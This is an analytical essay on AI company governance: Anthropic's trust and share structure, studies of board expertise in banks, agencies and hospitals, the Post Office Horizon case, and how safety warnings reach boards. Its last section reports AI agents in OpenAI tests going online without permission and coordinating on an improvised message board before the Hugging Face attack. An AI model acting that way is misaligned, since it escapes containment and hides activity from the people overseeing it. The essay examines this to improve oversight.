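The trust gained its power in stages, partly because its design was experimental and Anthropic wanted time to correct mistakes. In December 2023 the trust elected one of five directors. Anthropic had promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years, and in April 2026 it announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan had achieved this. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, later gave a qualified yes ("Kinda") to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

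An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that even with its full powers the trust "could not remove the CEO or President". If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei as CEO, they would need directors willing to remove him.

### What the founders control

Anthropic divides its shares into five classes, so that owning a large part of the company does not give an investor proportional voting power.

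| Class | Who holds it | Votes on general matters | Share in profits? | Special features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes | The only class on sale to the public |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1%, from a single share | No | Starts to expire when two or fewer founders or their successors remain |
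| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | No | Elects and removes the trust's directors |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | None | Yes | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unrelated buyer |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | No | Votes on certain special matters; expires with Class F |

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can decide an ordinary shareholder vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Together, the founders own only about 10% of the company. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objected that public shareholders have "zero voice" in how Anthropic is run, though their votes could matter if the Class F share ever expires.

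This arrangement spreads power more widely than Zuckerberg's does. Dario Amodei needs three other founders to win a vote and cannot dismiss the trust's directors. But the seven founders have worked together for years, and Reuters described them as a bloc that has stayed united since they left OpenAI, so they may not restrain one another much.

The Class F share also gave the founders a board seat that investors used to fill. In 2023 Anthropic created a seat for investors to represent their views directly "into the future". Before the listing, holders of preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi, whose firm is an investor. Under the plan for the listing, Class A and Class F shareholders together elect three directors: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and one other. With 50.1% of the vote, the founders can choose all three.

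### The seventh seat

News reports differ on who fills the other four seats. According to Reuters, the trust elects all four, but according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, it elects only three directly. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent to that person's appointment or removal.

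La Nación's version is probably right. Its article followed the public filing of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, whereas Reuters worked in September from an early copy of the prospectus. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and reviewed the filing at length, also called one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the rest. Reuters may have left out the exception. In the passage La Nación quotes, Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove these directors.

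Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, sits on its nominating committee, which limits the trust's power over board seats. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to consist of independent directors, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and the exemption allows Amodei to serve on the committee.

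Suppose that the trust's directors want to replace Dario Amodei as chief executive and the founders do not. If a simple majority of a full board is enough, they need four votes out of seven. The three directors whom the trust elects directly would therefore need the seventh director's vote. If the seventh sided with the founders, they would lose by four votes to three, and the trust could not replace that director without the committee's consent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told La Nación that trustees who disagree with directors "may not be able to remove a majority".

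The seventh director could still vote against the founders once in office. If removal requires the agreement of both the trust and the committee, neither could easily remove this director over a vote it disliked, so the director might be the most independent person on the board. The trust's directors could also seek a fourth vote from the third shareholder-elected director, who need not be a founder. But the founders could refuse to re-elect anyone who helped dismiss Dario Amodei.

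An empty seat would favour the founders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the trust had filled only three of its four seats by early October. Jay Kreps, whose seat was in doubt, had therefore probably left. With six directors, the vote on Dario Amodei's job could end three to three, and the charter in force at the time let the chief executive break a tie. Anthropic may have changed that rule when it listed. If it did not, he could cast the deciding vote himself, unless a rule on conflicts of interest prevented it. The founders could also keep the seat empty by refusing every nominee, if it is the one that needs the committee's consent.

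### Who can overrule the trust

Even if the trust's directors won such a vote, the founders might be able to take away the trust's powers. In 2023, Anthropic expected that most changes to the trust would be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. But because the design was experimental, it also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders, well above half, change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required proportion rises as the trust gains power, but Anthropic did not say what it was.

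AI Lab Watch, a project that scrutinised AI developers' safety practices, argued that Anthropic's trust might be powerless. It pointed out that Anthropic had not published the trust's details or shown that the trustees could act against shareholders' wishes. In June 2026 Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could still terminate the trust, a provision it called a "kill switch".

The LessWrong post reports finding nothing in Anthropic's charter, as it stood in October, that would let shareholders overrule the trust. Even converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. The post concludes that any power to override the trust must come from the trust agreement, which was not public. The charter appeared protective, but outsiders could not check whether the agreement let shareholders end the trust.

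Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees get Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes will tend to have given up a lot of money. They may care about the mission more than a typical investor does, but they also work for the founders and may trust them more than they trust five outsiders.

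If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is better protected from investors who want faster releases than from the founders. That is a serious limitation, because Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust could ensure its leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. The trust would be most useful if those leaders had started to race, but they might then persuade employees that the trustees were wrong. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote, which OpenAI's staff did not have when they helped to bring Altman back.

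The founders' control can end. A founder leaves Founder LLC by quitting, dying or selling too many shares, and the others can remove a founder for "cause". Once only two founders or successors remain, the Class F share begins to expire. Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder for a hostile buyer to replace the directors quickly. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. But by Anthropic's own forecasts, AI may have transformed the world long before then, and the most dangerous release decisions may already have been made.

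Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing the Class T share. If someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission obtained the share, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, but the new holder could choose directors who interpreted those provisions very differently.

### From alignment research to economics and physics

The first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, named in 2023, were Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher; Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute with a long history in defence; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US. TheWrap linked at least two of them, Christiano and Robinson, to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much effort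 into reducing risks from AI. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the trustees as experts in AI and ethics.

Shah now chairs the trust, and the trustees who have joined since come from other fields. Richard Fontaine is a national security expert, and Ben Bernanke is an economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic announced in January 2026, comes from law and international affairs. Chris Stubbs, who joined in October, is an astrophysicist at Harvard (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Christiano, once the trust's best-known alignment researcher, now oversees a competitor.

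Mowshowitz concludes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic still describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic published Shah's reasons for the appointment: AI was reshaping economies, security and the balance of power between countries, and the trust needed leaders who understood this. A trustee who understands geopolitics could help Anthropic deal with governments, but Shah's reasons have little to do with whether a model is safe to release.

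The contrast with 2023 is smaller than it may seem. Only one of the original five was an alignment researcher by profession, and Matheny already gave the trust a member from national security. Stubbs is also a scientist, and an astrophysicist has plenty of practice judging whether messy data support a conclusion. That could help the trustees decide how much confidence to place in a set of safety tests.

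Trustees do not approve releases, so they may not need to know as much about AI as the people who do. They need to choose good directors and support them when the founders object. Bernanke, who ran a central bank through a financial crisis, may be better prepared for that pressure than many AI researchers. Kahn warned that the listing would strain Anthropic's governance further. Trustees with established reputations and no financial stake have less to fear from a quarrel with the company.

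The directors the trust has chosen support Mowshowitz's argument more than the trust's own membership does. Its three remaining appointees in October were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Narasimhan, none of whom is an AI researcher. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, Daniela Amodei praised his experience of bringing new medicines to patients in a heavily regulated industry. In a statement Anthropic published, Liddell said that "the governance of transformative technologies matters as much as the technologies themselves". These are reasonable grounds for choosing a director, but the trustees have picked three people with similar gaps in their knowledge.

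Trustees without technical training may find it hard to recruit an AI researcher who would challenge Dario Amodei. They would have to tell a strong candidate from a merely confident one, and many of the people best placed to advise them work for Anthropic or a competitor. If the trust's fourth seat is still empty, they could nominate an independent researcher for it. But if that is also the seat that needs the nominating committee's consent, the founders would have a say in the choice.

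## Evidence from other sectors on political appointment and board expertise

There are too few AI developers to test whether appointers who know little about AI choose weaker boards. The evidence comes from banks, government agencies and hospitals, where politicians often make the appointments and researchers can measure outcomes such as bad loans or deaths.

### How an appointer could weaken challenge

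An appointer without technical knowledge could weaken a board in four ways. First, the appointer may choose people who cannot judge technical work, because the appointer cannot tell who can. Second, the appointer may select for a quality that is easier to recognise, such as loyalty, and directors who owe their seats to someone's goodwill have a reason to please that person. Third, political appointees often leave when their patron does, which may be just as they begin to understand the organisation. Fourth, directors who know they were not chosen for technical knowledge may defer to the staff who have it, even on questions that don't require it.

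These problems need different remedies. Training helps directors who cannot judge the work but does not address loyalty. Longer terms give directors time to learn but also keep the loyal ones in place. Deference is the hardest to study, because researchers can count a director's degrees and months in office but would have to be in the boardroom to notice a question the director decided not to ask. The statistical studies therefore cover knowledge, loyalty and tenure. The best evidence on deference comes from a public inquiry that could read a board's minutes and question its members.

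### Politicians in charge of banks and agencies

Spain's savings banks, the *cajas*, had no shareholders. Regional and local governments appointed many of their board members. Depositors, employees and founding bodies filled the other seats, often with politicians. Most *cajas* lent heavily to property developers before 2007, but some suffered far more than others when the boom ended.

Cuñat and Garicano (2010), in *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?*, looked for the reason in the chairmen's careers. For each bank, they averaged the backgrounds of everyone who had chaired it since 2001, weighted by years served. They compared these averages with the share of the bank's loans that were going bad in July 2009, about 4% at a typical bank. In their main regression, which covered 37 banks and controlled for bank size, banking experience was associated with 1.2 percentage points fewer bad loans,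 postgraduate education with 1.0 point fewer, and a past in public office with 0.8 points more. Together, these estimates imply about three points more bad loans under a former politician with neither qualification than under a chairman with both and no political past, enough to take a typical bank from 4% to 7%.

The result for public office is the least secure of these. It was significant only at the 10% level, and when the researchers tested it without the other two characteristics, it fell to about half a point, which could easily be chance. Their account of four banks in Andalusia suggests a reason, though four banks are too few to settle the question: a political appointee may also know the business. An economist with a doctorate, who had also served as a deputy minister for the economy, had run Unicaja since 1991, and 2.9% of its loans were bad. At CajaSur, where the last three chairmen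 were Catholic priests trained in theology, the figure was 7.8%.

Who appointed the rest of the board mattered less than the debate in Spain had assumed. The share of seats that governments filled had no clear relationship with bad loans. Neither did the share of directors who were politicians, whoever had appointed them, until the researchers allowed for three Basque banks whose boards were full of politicians and which had lent cautiously. Among the other banks, one with a board made up entirely of politicians would have had a bad-loan rate over two percentage points higher than one with no politicians on its board. The rate was about half a percentage point lower for every additional 11% of board seats held by the founding bodies.

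Cuñat and Garicano suggest that boards may have been too weak to restrain their chairmen, in which case it would hardly matter who sat on them. Chairmen of cajas had important executive powers, so the study is better evidence about who should run a bank than about who should oversee one. The researchers also could not show that poor qualifications caused the losses. A region with a weak economy and a habit of patronage might produce both unqualified chairmen and bad loans. They left out one bank, Caja Castilla-La Mancha, which reported 17.3% after the Bank of Spain took it over, because they thought the central bank had applied different accounting standards. The education result was no longer significant when that bank was included.

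Spain reformed the governance of the cajas later in 2010, and a senior official quoted by LSE said the study had contributed to the move towards professional, independent boards.

In 2006, before the crash, banks whose chairmen had held public office earned slightly higher returns on their assets than other banks. This is the most worrying result for anyone choosing directors, because anyone judging those chairmen on that year's results would have reappointed them.

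American data separate the effects of knowledge and tenure more clearly. The George W. Bush administration graded federal programmes from 0 to 100 on their purpose, planning, management and results. Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, matched the grades of 614 programmes to the careers of the heads of the bureaus responsible for them. Some of these bureau chiefs were career civil servants and the rest were political appointees, most of whom needed Senate approval.

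| | Career managers | Appointees confirmed by the Senate | Other political appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had worked in the bureau before | 71% | 25% | 37% |
| Average time in post | 38 months | 20 months | 17 months |
| Had managed in the private sector | 4% | 46% | 52% |
| Average budget of a programme | $411 million | $2.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Average grade | 69.6 | 63.5 | 58.7 |

Appointees ran bigger programmes, which may be harder to manage. After Lewis allowed for size, type of programme and several other differences, appointees' programmes still scored five to six points lower, a modest gap roughly equal to the distance between the 10th percentile and the 5th.

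Knowledge of the bureau explained much of the gap between appointees and career staff. Chiefs who had worked in the bureau before scored four to six points higher. Ten more months in post was associated with about two more points, a benefit that continued for at least seven years. Appointees matched or beat career staff on postgraduate degrees and private management experience, but neither made a measurable difference. Appointees who had worked in Congress or the White House were better at giving a programme a clear purpose, but this didn't carry over to its results.

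Bureau chiefs with fixed terms, whom the president could not easily replace, scored 11 to 12 points higher than other chiefs, about twice the gap between appointees and career staff. This supports Caputo's argument for protecting experts from dismissal, although few programmes had such chiefs and their agencies may have differed in other ways.

The president's own budget office, working with the agencies, produced the grades Lewis used. Any favouritism would probably have helped the president's appointees, so the real gap may be larger. But in his full models, the gap was no longer significant when he used the office's broader categories, such as "effective" and "adequate", instead of the numerical grades. He also tested whether presidents gave appointees the hardest programmes and found no sign of it, but no statistical test can rule this out.

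The effect of loyalty is harder to isolate because loyal appointees may also be less qualified. Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, came closest by comparing appointees with one another. Across 1,016 programmes, those run by people from the president's campaign or party had lower performance scores than those run by other appointees or by career staff. Appointing supporters as a reward seems to harm performance more than appointing outsiders for other reasons.

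### Do boards with more expertise take fewer risks?

German banks allow a cleaner test of oversight because the law requires each to have a management board, which runs the bank, and a separate supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers. Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime crisis and board (in-) competence*, examined the biographies of 593 supervisory board members at the 29 largest banks. They gave each member one point for each of 14 criteria met in education, finance and management, such as having worked in banking. Each board's competence score was its members' average.

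Banks whose supervisors scored higher on the index lost less in the crisis of 2007 and 2008, relative to their assets. The two economists reported in a column for VoxEU that supervisors of state-owned banks scored lower than those of private banks on every part of the index. Several state-owned banks had disastrous losses, and many of their directors did not understand the complex products their banks had bought.

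However, state ownership could explain both the weak boards and the losses. Most of the big public banks also had state guarantees until 2005, which let them borrow cheaply and left them with a lot of money to invest. With only 29 banks, it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the directors' inexperience. The index also records only what directors had done before they joined, not whether they asked difficult questions once on the board.

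Since 2009, German law has required a bank's supervisory board as a whole to have the knowledge, skills and experience to monitor its managers. Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, repeated the scoring for 2023 at the 17 banks that remained. Scores had risen only slightly, public banks still scored well below private ones, and mostly the same banks scored lowest. The financial regulator, BaFin, can block an unqualified candidate but has rejected very few since 2010. A rule that requires expertise seems to achieve little if the regulator rarely enforces it and those who appoint board members do not want to choose differently.

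Hau and colleagues blame similar appointments for the downfall of Credit Suisse in 2023. They cite a financial journalist's complaint that in 2015 its vice-chairman was Severin Schwan, the head of the drug company Roche, and that another director, Sebastian Thrun, was an expert on self-driving cars. Anthropic's board has a similar problem, as it includes the head of another Swiss drug company, Novartis, but no independent AI researcher. But Credit Suisse had many other troubles, and one failure cannot show that bankers in those seats would have prevented it.

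More than a dozen later studies have tested whether expert boards help banks in other countries, and Hau and colleagues report that the vast majority found a significant link with performance. Performance usually meant return on assets or equity, which a bank can raise by taking more risk. The studies that looked directly at risk are less consistent. One, of 72 banks in 17 countries, found that those with more experienced boards needed fewer bailouts. Another, of 72 American bank holding companies, found that financial experience on the board was associated with weaker risk management and more bad loans, according to the same review.

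Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson reported the best-known result of this second kind in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014). They measured how many independent directors at American bank holding companies had a background in finance. Before the crisis, banks with more of these experts took more risk, as measured from both balance sheets and share prices. During the crisis, the same banks performed worse.

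The experts probably understood the risks and approved of them. Shareholders keep the profits when a bank's gamble succeeds, while deposit insurance and government rescues cover part of the loss when it fails. A director who understands this and works for the shareholders has good reason to support the gamble. It may also be that the strategy led to the experts' appointment, because banks already planning to take more risk recruited directors who were comfortable with it.

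The German and American results are compatible. Supervisors of German public banks may have let managers buy securities that neither group understood, whereas American experts supported risks they understood well. Knowledge helps directors pursue whatever goals they have, so it matters a great deal whether safety is one of them. An AI researcher who believed the company had to launch first could give the board an unusually persuasive argument for skipping a test.

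In hospitals, the experts' professional goals are closer to the public's. *Clinicians on the Board* (2013), by Gianluca Veronesi, Ian Kirkpatrick and Francesco Vallascas, found that English public hospitals with a higher share of clinicians on the board received better quality ratings. The benefit came mainly from doctors, with much weaker evidence for nurses and other professions. Successful hospitals might find it easier to attract doctors to their boards, but the researchers tested for this and still found an effect.

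However, doctors on English hospital boards often work in the hospital they govern. A medical director knows which ward is short of staff and which surgeon worries the nurses, while an outside doctor with the same training would not. Part of the apparent benefit of expertise may therefore come from a smaller information gap. Hau and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 479 American banks by Fernandes and Fich with a similar result. Directors' experience inside the bank was associated with stronger capital and less need for government money, while financial experience from elsewhere had no clear effect. Lewis also found that experience in the bureau helped, but experience in another department did not.

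Boards also differ in what they pay attention to, which depends less on their members' training. Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein surveyed the chairs of American non-profit hospitals for *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care* (2010). Fewer than half put quality of care among their board's top two priorities. Among chairs whose hospitals performed poorly on standard measures of quality, none said their hospital was worse than a typical one, and more than half thought it was better. These chairs could have learned how their hospital performed by asking for a comparison with other hospitals, which doesn't require a medical degree.

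Thomas Tsai and colleagues followed this up in 2015 with a study of hospitals in the United States and England. Where boards paid more attention to clinical quality, managers monitored it more closely, and better-managed hospitals gave better care. The direction of cause is uncertain, because good managers may be the ones who bring quality data to the board. But lay directors can start paying more attention to quality at their next meeting, whereas replacing them with experts may take years.

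### The Post Office and Horizon

The board of Britain's Post Office failed on a technical subject even after outside experts had written to it in plain English. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of the Post Office's branches. From 1999 they had to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, which sometimes showed that money was missing when it was not. The Post Office made subpostmasters repay the supposed shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, and some went to prison. *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports that the chair of the public inquiry, Sir Wyn Williams, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what they suffered.

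The government became the Post Office's sole direct owner in 2012. It wanted the company to support itself commercially and to keep branches open as a public service, two aims that sometimes conflicted. Williams asked two governance specialists, Dawson and Steward, to assess how the company's leaders behaved. *Reflections on a Selection of Evidence Before the Inquiry* (Dawson and Steward, 2024) describes directors preoccupied with survival, funding and the brand. The specialists found that the board had little time left for subjects it considered "operational", including Horizon and the prosecutions.

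By then, members of Parliament and a campaign group had spent years arguing that the convictions were unsafe. The Post Office had brought in Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, to investigate. On 8 July 2013 the firm published an eight-page interim report that readers could understand without any knowledge of programming. Second Sight reported that it had so far found no system-wide fault in the software, which gave the board a reason to relax. But it also described faults that had affected some branches and criticised how the Post Office investigated and supported subpostmasters.

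The board met on 16 July. According to The Post Office Project's summary of Dawson and Steward's findings, directors preferred to blame the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, for supposedly mismanaging the investigation, and did not engage with what the investigators had found. The general counsel was excluded from the meeting, so the directors could not question the executive who knew most about the legal side of the affair.

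Executives treated the complaints as a question about technology and thought that showing Horizon was "robust" would close the matter. The board accepted this, and Dawson and Steward think managers gradually stopped testing the system and began trying to prove what they already believed. But a system can work correctly for almost every transaction and still produce false evidence against one subpostmaster. The directors needed to know whether the company had prosecuted people using unreliable data, and a lawyer or a magistrate could have asked that as easily as an engineer.

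That same month, Simon Clarke, a barrister who advised the Post Office on prosecutions, warned it that its main expert witness had failed to tell courts about known faults. Even so, in November the first item on the company's list of its most serious risks was "allegations relating to the integrity of the Horizon system". An update for the board said that the allegations, if not contained, could damage partnerships, expansion and public confidence. Dawson and Steward found no hint in it that the Post Office might have convicted innocent people. A director who saw Horizon at the top of the list might have felt that the risk was under control.

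The Post Office dismissed Second Sight in 2015. It then spent more than £100 million of public money fighting subpostmasters in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. It lost the case in 2019. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, the compensation bill had passed £1.7 billion by the end of September 2026.

A software engineer on the Post Office board would probably have helped a little. An engineer would know that every large system has faults and might have asked for the list of known ones when executives called Horizon robust. But the board already had an independent expert's report and did not use it. Dawson and Steward conclude that the directors had enough information to challenge the executives and failed to do so. They describe a "governance failure" in which the board habitually left everything about Horizon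 to management despite signs of serious risk. The directors seem to have made the same mistake as Paula Vennells, the chief executive at the time, who told the inquiry that she had been "too trusting", according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*.

The case provides less evidence about political appointment. A minister's approval may have encouraged directors to focus on the finances the government cared about, but private shareholders would have cared about them too. Dawson and Steward also chose three episodes from a scandal whose outcome they already knew, and their job was to give an opinion, not to establish facts.

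The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not yet given its verdict on the Post Office board. Its first volume, published in July 2025, covered the human impact and compensation, though the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, also concluded that senior employees knew or should have known that the older version of Horizon could make errors. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, he explained that he will publish the other five volumes together because most of them are "inextricably linked". The inquiry is now giving the people it criticises a chance to respond. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that the police are focusing on 15 suspects.

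### What carries over to AI developers

Researchers can eventually compare bank and hospital boards by counting bad loans and deaths, but the worst AI risks have no such track record. If a board releases a model that might help someone make a pathogen and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the directors judged well or were lucky. Cajas with political chairmen looked slightly better than the rest until the crisis, which shows how misleading a good record can be. Several years of releases without a catastrophe would be similarly weak evidence that a developer had chosen the right directors.

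Smaller failures are easier to count. Outsiders could compare how often each developer's models escaped a test environment, how many tests staff had left unfinished at launch and how often executives overruled the safety team. Together, these figures could show whether a board's composition makes any difference, although they don't measure the disaster people fear most, just as a hospital's infection rate doesn't measure its death rate. Developers would have to publish the figures, and with so few companies the comparison would still be rough.

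Unlike the governments that filled seats at the cajas, Anthropic's trustees have no supporters to reward or elections to win, so they have less reason to choose directors for their loyalty. However, they may not recognise technical skill. The company's founders can judge an AI researcher better than almost anyone, but they have more to gain than the trustees from a friendly board.

Most of the evidence in favour of expertise concerns people who run organisations, such as bureau chiefs and the chairmen of Spanish savings banks (cajas). Anthropic already has an AI researcher as its chief executive. There is less evidence for putting more AI researchers on its board, and it comes mainly from the German banks and the English hospitals. The evidence from the American banks suggests that experts may use their knowledge to support more risk.

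Cuñat and Garicano proposed that someone with advanced knowledge of banking chair each caja, and that a representative of society, who would not need that knowledge, chair the foundation that spent the caja's profits. OpenAI's arrangement is almost the reverse. Its two AI researchers have votes on the charity's board but not on the business's board, although they can still help to halt a release through the safety committee.

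Lewis's finding that experience inside the organisation was worth more than general qualifications also creates a difficulty for independent directors, because people who have worked for an AI developer are usually not independent of it. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, is unusual in having this experience but no longer being an employee. Other directors can learn by staying, as the bureau chiefs did. The chiefs kept improving for seven years or more, but federal bureaus change slowly. A director who joined an AI developer seven years ago would have started before ChatGPT existed, and much of what they first learned about the company's models would now be out of date.

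## How safety information reaches the board, and how it is lost

The Post Office's directors had a critical report and did not use it. Directors of AI developers may never receive such a report, because the people who first see a model do something alarming usually work several levels below the board. Any of the managers, safety staff or executives in between can decide that a warning isn't worth passing on.

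### From the engineer to the director

Suppose an engineer reading test logs notices that a model has been online when it should have had no internet access. The engineer may take this for an ordinary bug, or may understand it and keep quiet. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that staff who see misconduct often feel torn between their values and their loyalty, and may fear retaliation. He adds that the people who evaluate a model often also develop it, so they have strong incentives to release it quickly and may play down a worrying result without realising it.

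Even if the engineer speaks up, the manager may ignore the warning to stay on schedule. Stopping a test over a false alarm causes a delay that the manager has to explain, while ignoring a real alarm usually has no consequences that week. A conscientious manager may fix the fault and close the ticket, which makes the network safer, but nobody higher up then learns that a model searched for a way around its limits.

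Safety teams judge the reports they receive against the developer's safety framework. A model that nears a threshold for biological weapons gets a formal assessment, which somebody has to read. Strange behaviour that fits none of the framework's categories may lead only to a conversation between colleagues. Reorganisations make such concerns easier to lose. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI dissolved four safety-focused teams in roughly two years, the last of them just before the Hugging Face attack. Staff who used to take concerns to those teams would have had to find somebody else to tell.

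Executives choose what goes into the board's papers, and Schuett warns that they may include only what they think the board wants to hear. A risk can also reach the board described as a different kind of problem. At the Post Office, the Horizon IT system topped the list of risks, but as a threat to the company's reputation.

Safety information can still be lost after it reaches the directors. A board that gets uncoordinated reports from compliance staff, quality controllers and outside auditors can suffer what Schuett calls "assurance fatigue". A non-expert director who opens a long set of papers the night before a meeting may not be able to tell which pages matter.

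These losses compound as a warning moves up the organization. Suppose four layers stand between the engineer and the board, and each passes on a warning with probability 0.7. The chance that the warning reaches the board is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, even though each layer passes on most of what it hears.

If staff also have a separate channel that reaches directors half the time, the board misses a warning only when both routes fail. The chance of that is 0.76 × 0.5, or 38%, so 62% of warnings arrive. To do as well without the separate channel, each layer would have to pass on about 89% of warnings instead of 70%.

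The 62% figure assumes that the two routes fail independently, which they probably do not. If every warning that survived the chain would also have come through the direct channel, the total would be only 50%. If fear made staff trust the direct channel so little that it worked one time in ten, the total would be lower still, at 32%. These probabilities are invented, and the real ones are unknown, but the calculation suggests that adding a second route can help more than modestly improving the first.

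Some filtering is necessary, because directors who received every alert from every test would soon stop reading them. But the alerts would often delay the work of the people best placed to sort them.

### What OpenAI's directors heard before November 2023

In the spring of 2026, former directors and executives of OpenAI testified in Musk v. Altman about the years before the board removed Altman. They described in unusual detail what the board had not known, though several of them had reasons to take a side.

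OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, said the board "voiced extreme concern" that this had happened "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). If so, the information was lost at the last step, between executives and the board. Executives knew a release was coming and could have told the directors in one email that required no AI training to understand. Zilis now works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children, so her account calls for some caution.

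The directors also learned late that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had given approval. Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, that the independent directors found out because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting. The warning bypassed every layer of management, but it depended on a chance encounter.

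In a recorded deposition, Mira Murati said Altman had told her, while she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Asked whether he had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no". According to Hagey's book, she had checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had given no such clearance.

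Skipping a safety review harms a board's knowledge more than failing to report one, because a director can still ask later for a result that executives withheld. When no review took place, a director who hears of no problems may assume that one did.

*There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, by Gold and Delouya for CNN, reports that when Musk's lawyer pressed Altman on the stand about former directors' accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of the accusations. He called his removal an "incredible betrayal". OpenAI denied Musk's claims as a whole and said he had sued to harm a competitor after failing to gain control of the company. OpenAI's published 2024 summary of a law firm's review attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. These replies are too general to settle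 whether Altman misreported what the lawyers had said.

Murati's account carries some weight because she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification for removing him. However, she has since co-founded her own AI company. Her main complaint was that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". To catch this, a director would have to ask two executives the same question separately and compare their answers.

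Technical knowledge did not protect OpenAI's board. Ilya Sutskever, one of its directors, was a co-founder and leading AI researcher who worked at the company every day. He testified that he had spent months gathering evidence of what he considered a pattern of deception by Sam Altman. He later voted to bring Altman back and said he regretted the removal.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

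Some OpenAI staff noticed signs of trouble almost eight weeks before the company connected its models to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds a June alert from the company's technical report. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) revealed an earlier warning in the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

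| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed or did | Where the warning stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Two employees emailed top executives to say that staff were not monitoring new models properly during tests | Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board |
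| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The security team opened an incident after an internal service failed | Staff repaired the service and resumed the evaluations without understanding what the agents' behaviour meant |
| 19 July | A second security alert led to a wider investigation | |
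| 20 July | Investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face, which had disclosed a break-in four days earlier | |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement | |

The emails fit the common idea of how a warning is lost, in which staff tell their superiors and the superiors put the schedule first. The two employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw the emails. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the reporters that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

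The events between May and July are harder to blame on anyone's ambition. A team had seen the message board in late May, and responders had traced an alert to it in June. Yet the people in charge on 5 July, who had to decide how seriously to take a failed service, did not know the message board existed. To be useful, the information only had to reach another team in the same company, not the directors.

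OpenAI has accepted much of this criticism. It wrote in August that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early signs had contributed to the incident, and that some of those signs should have prompted an earlier response.

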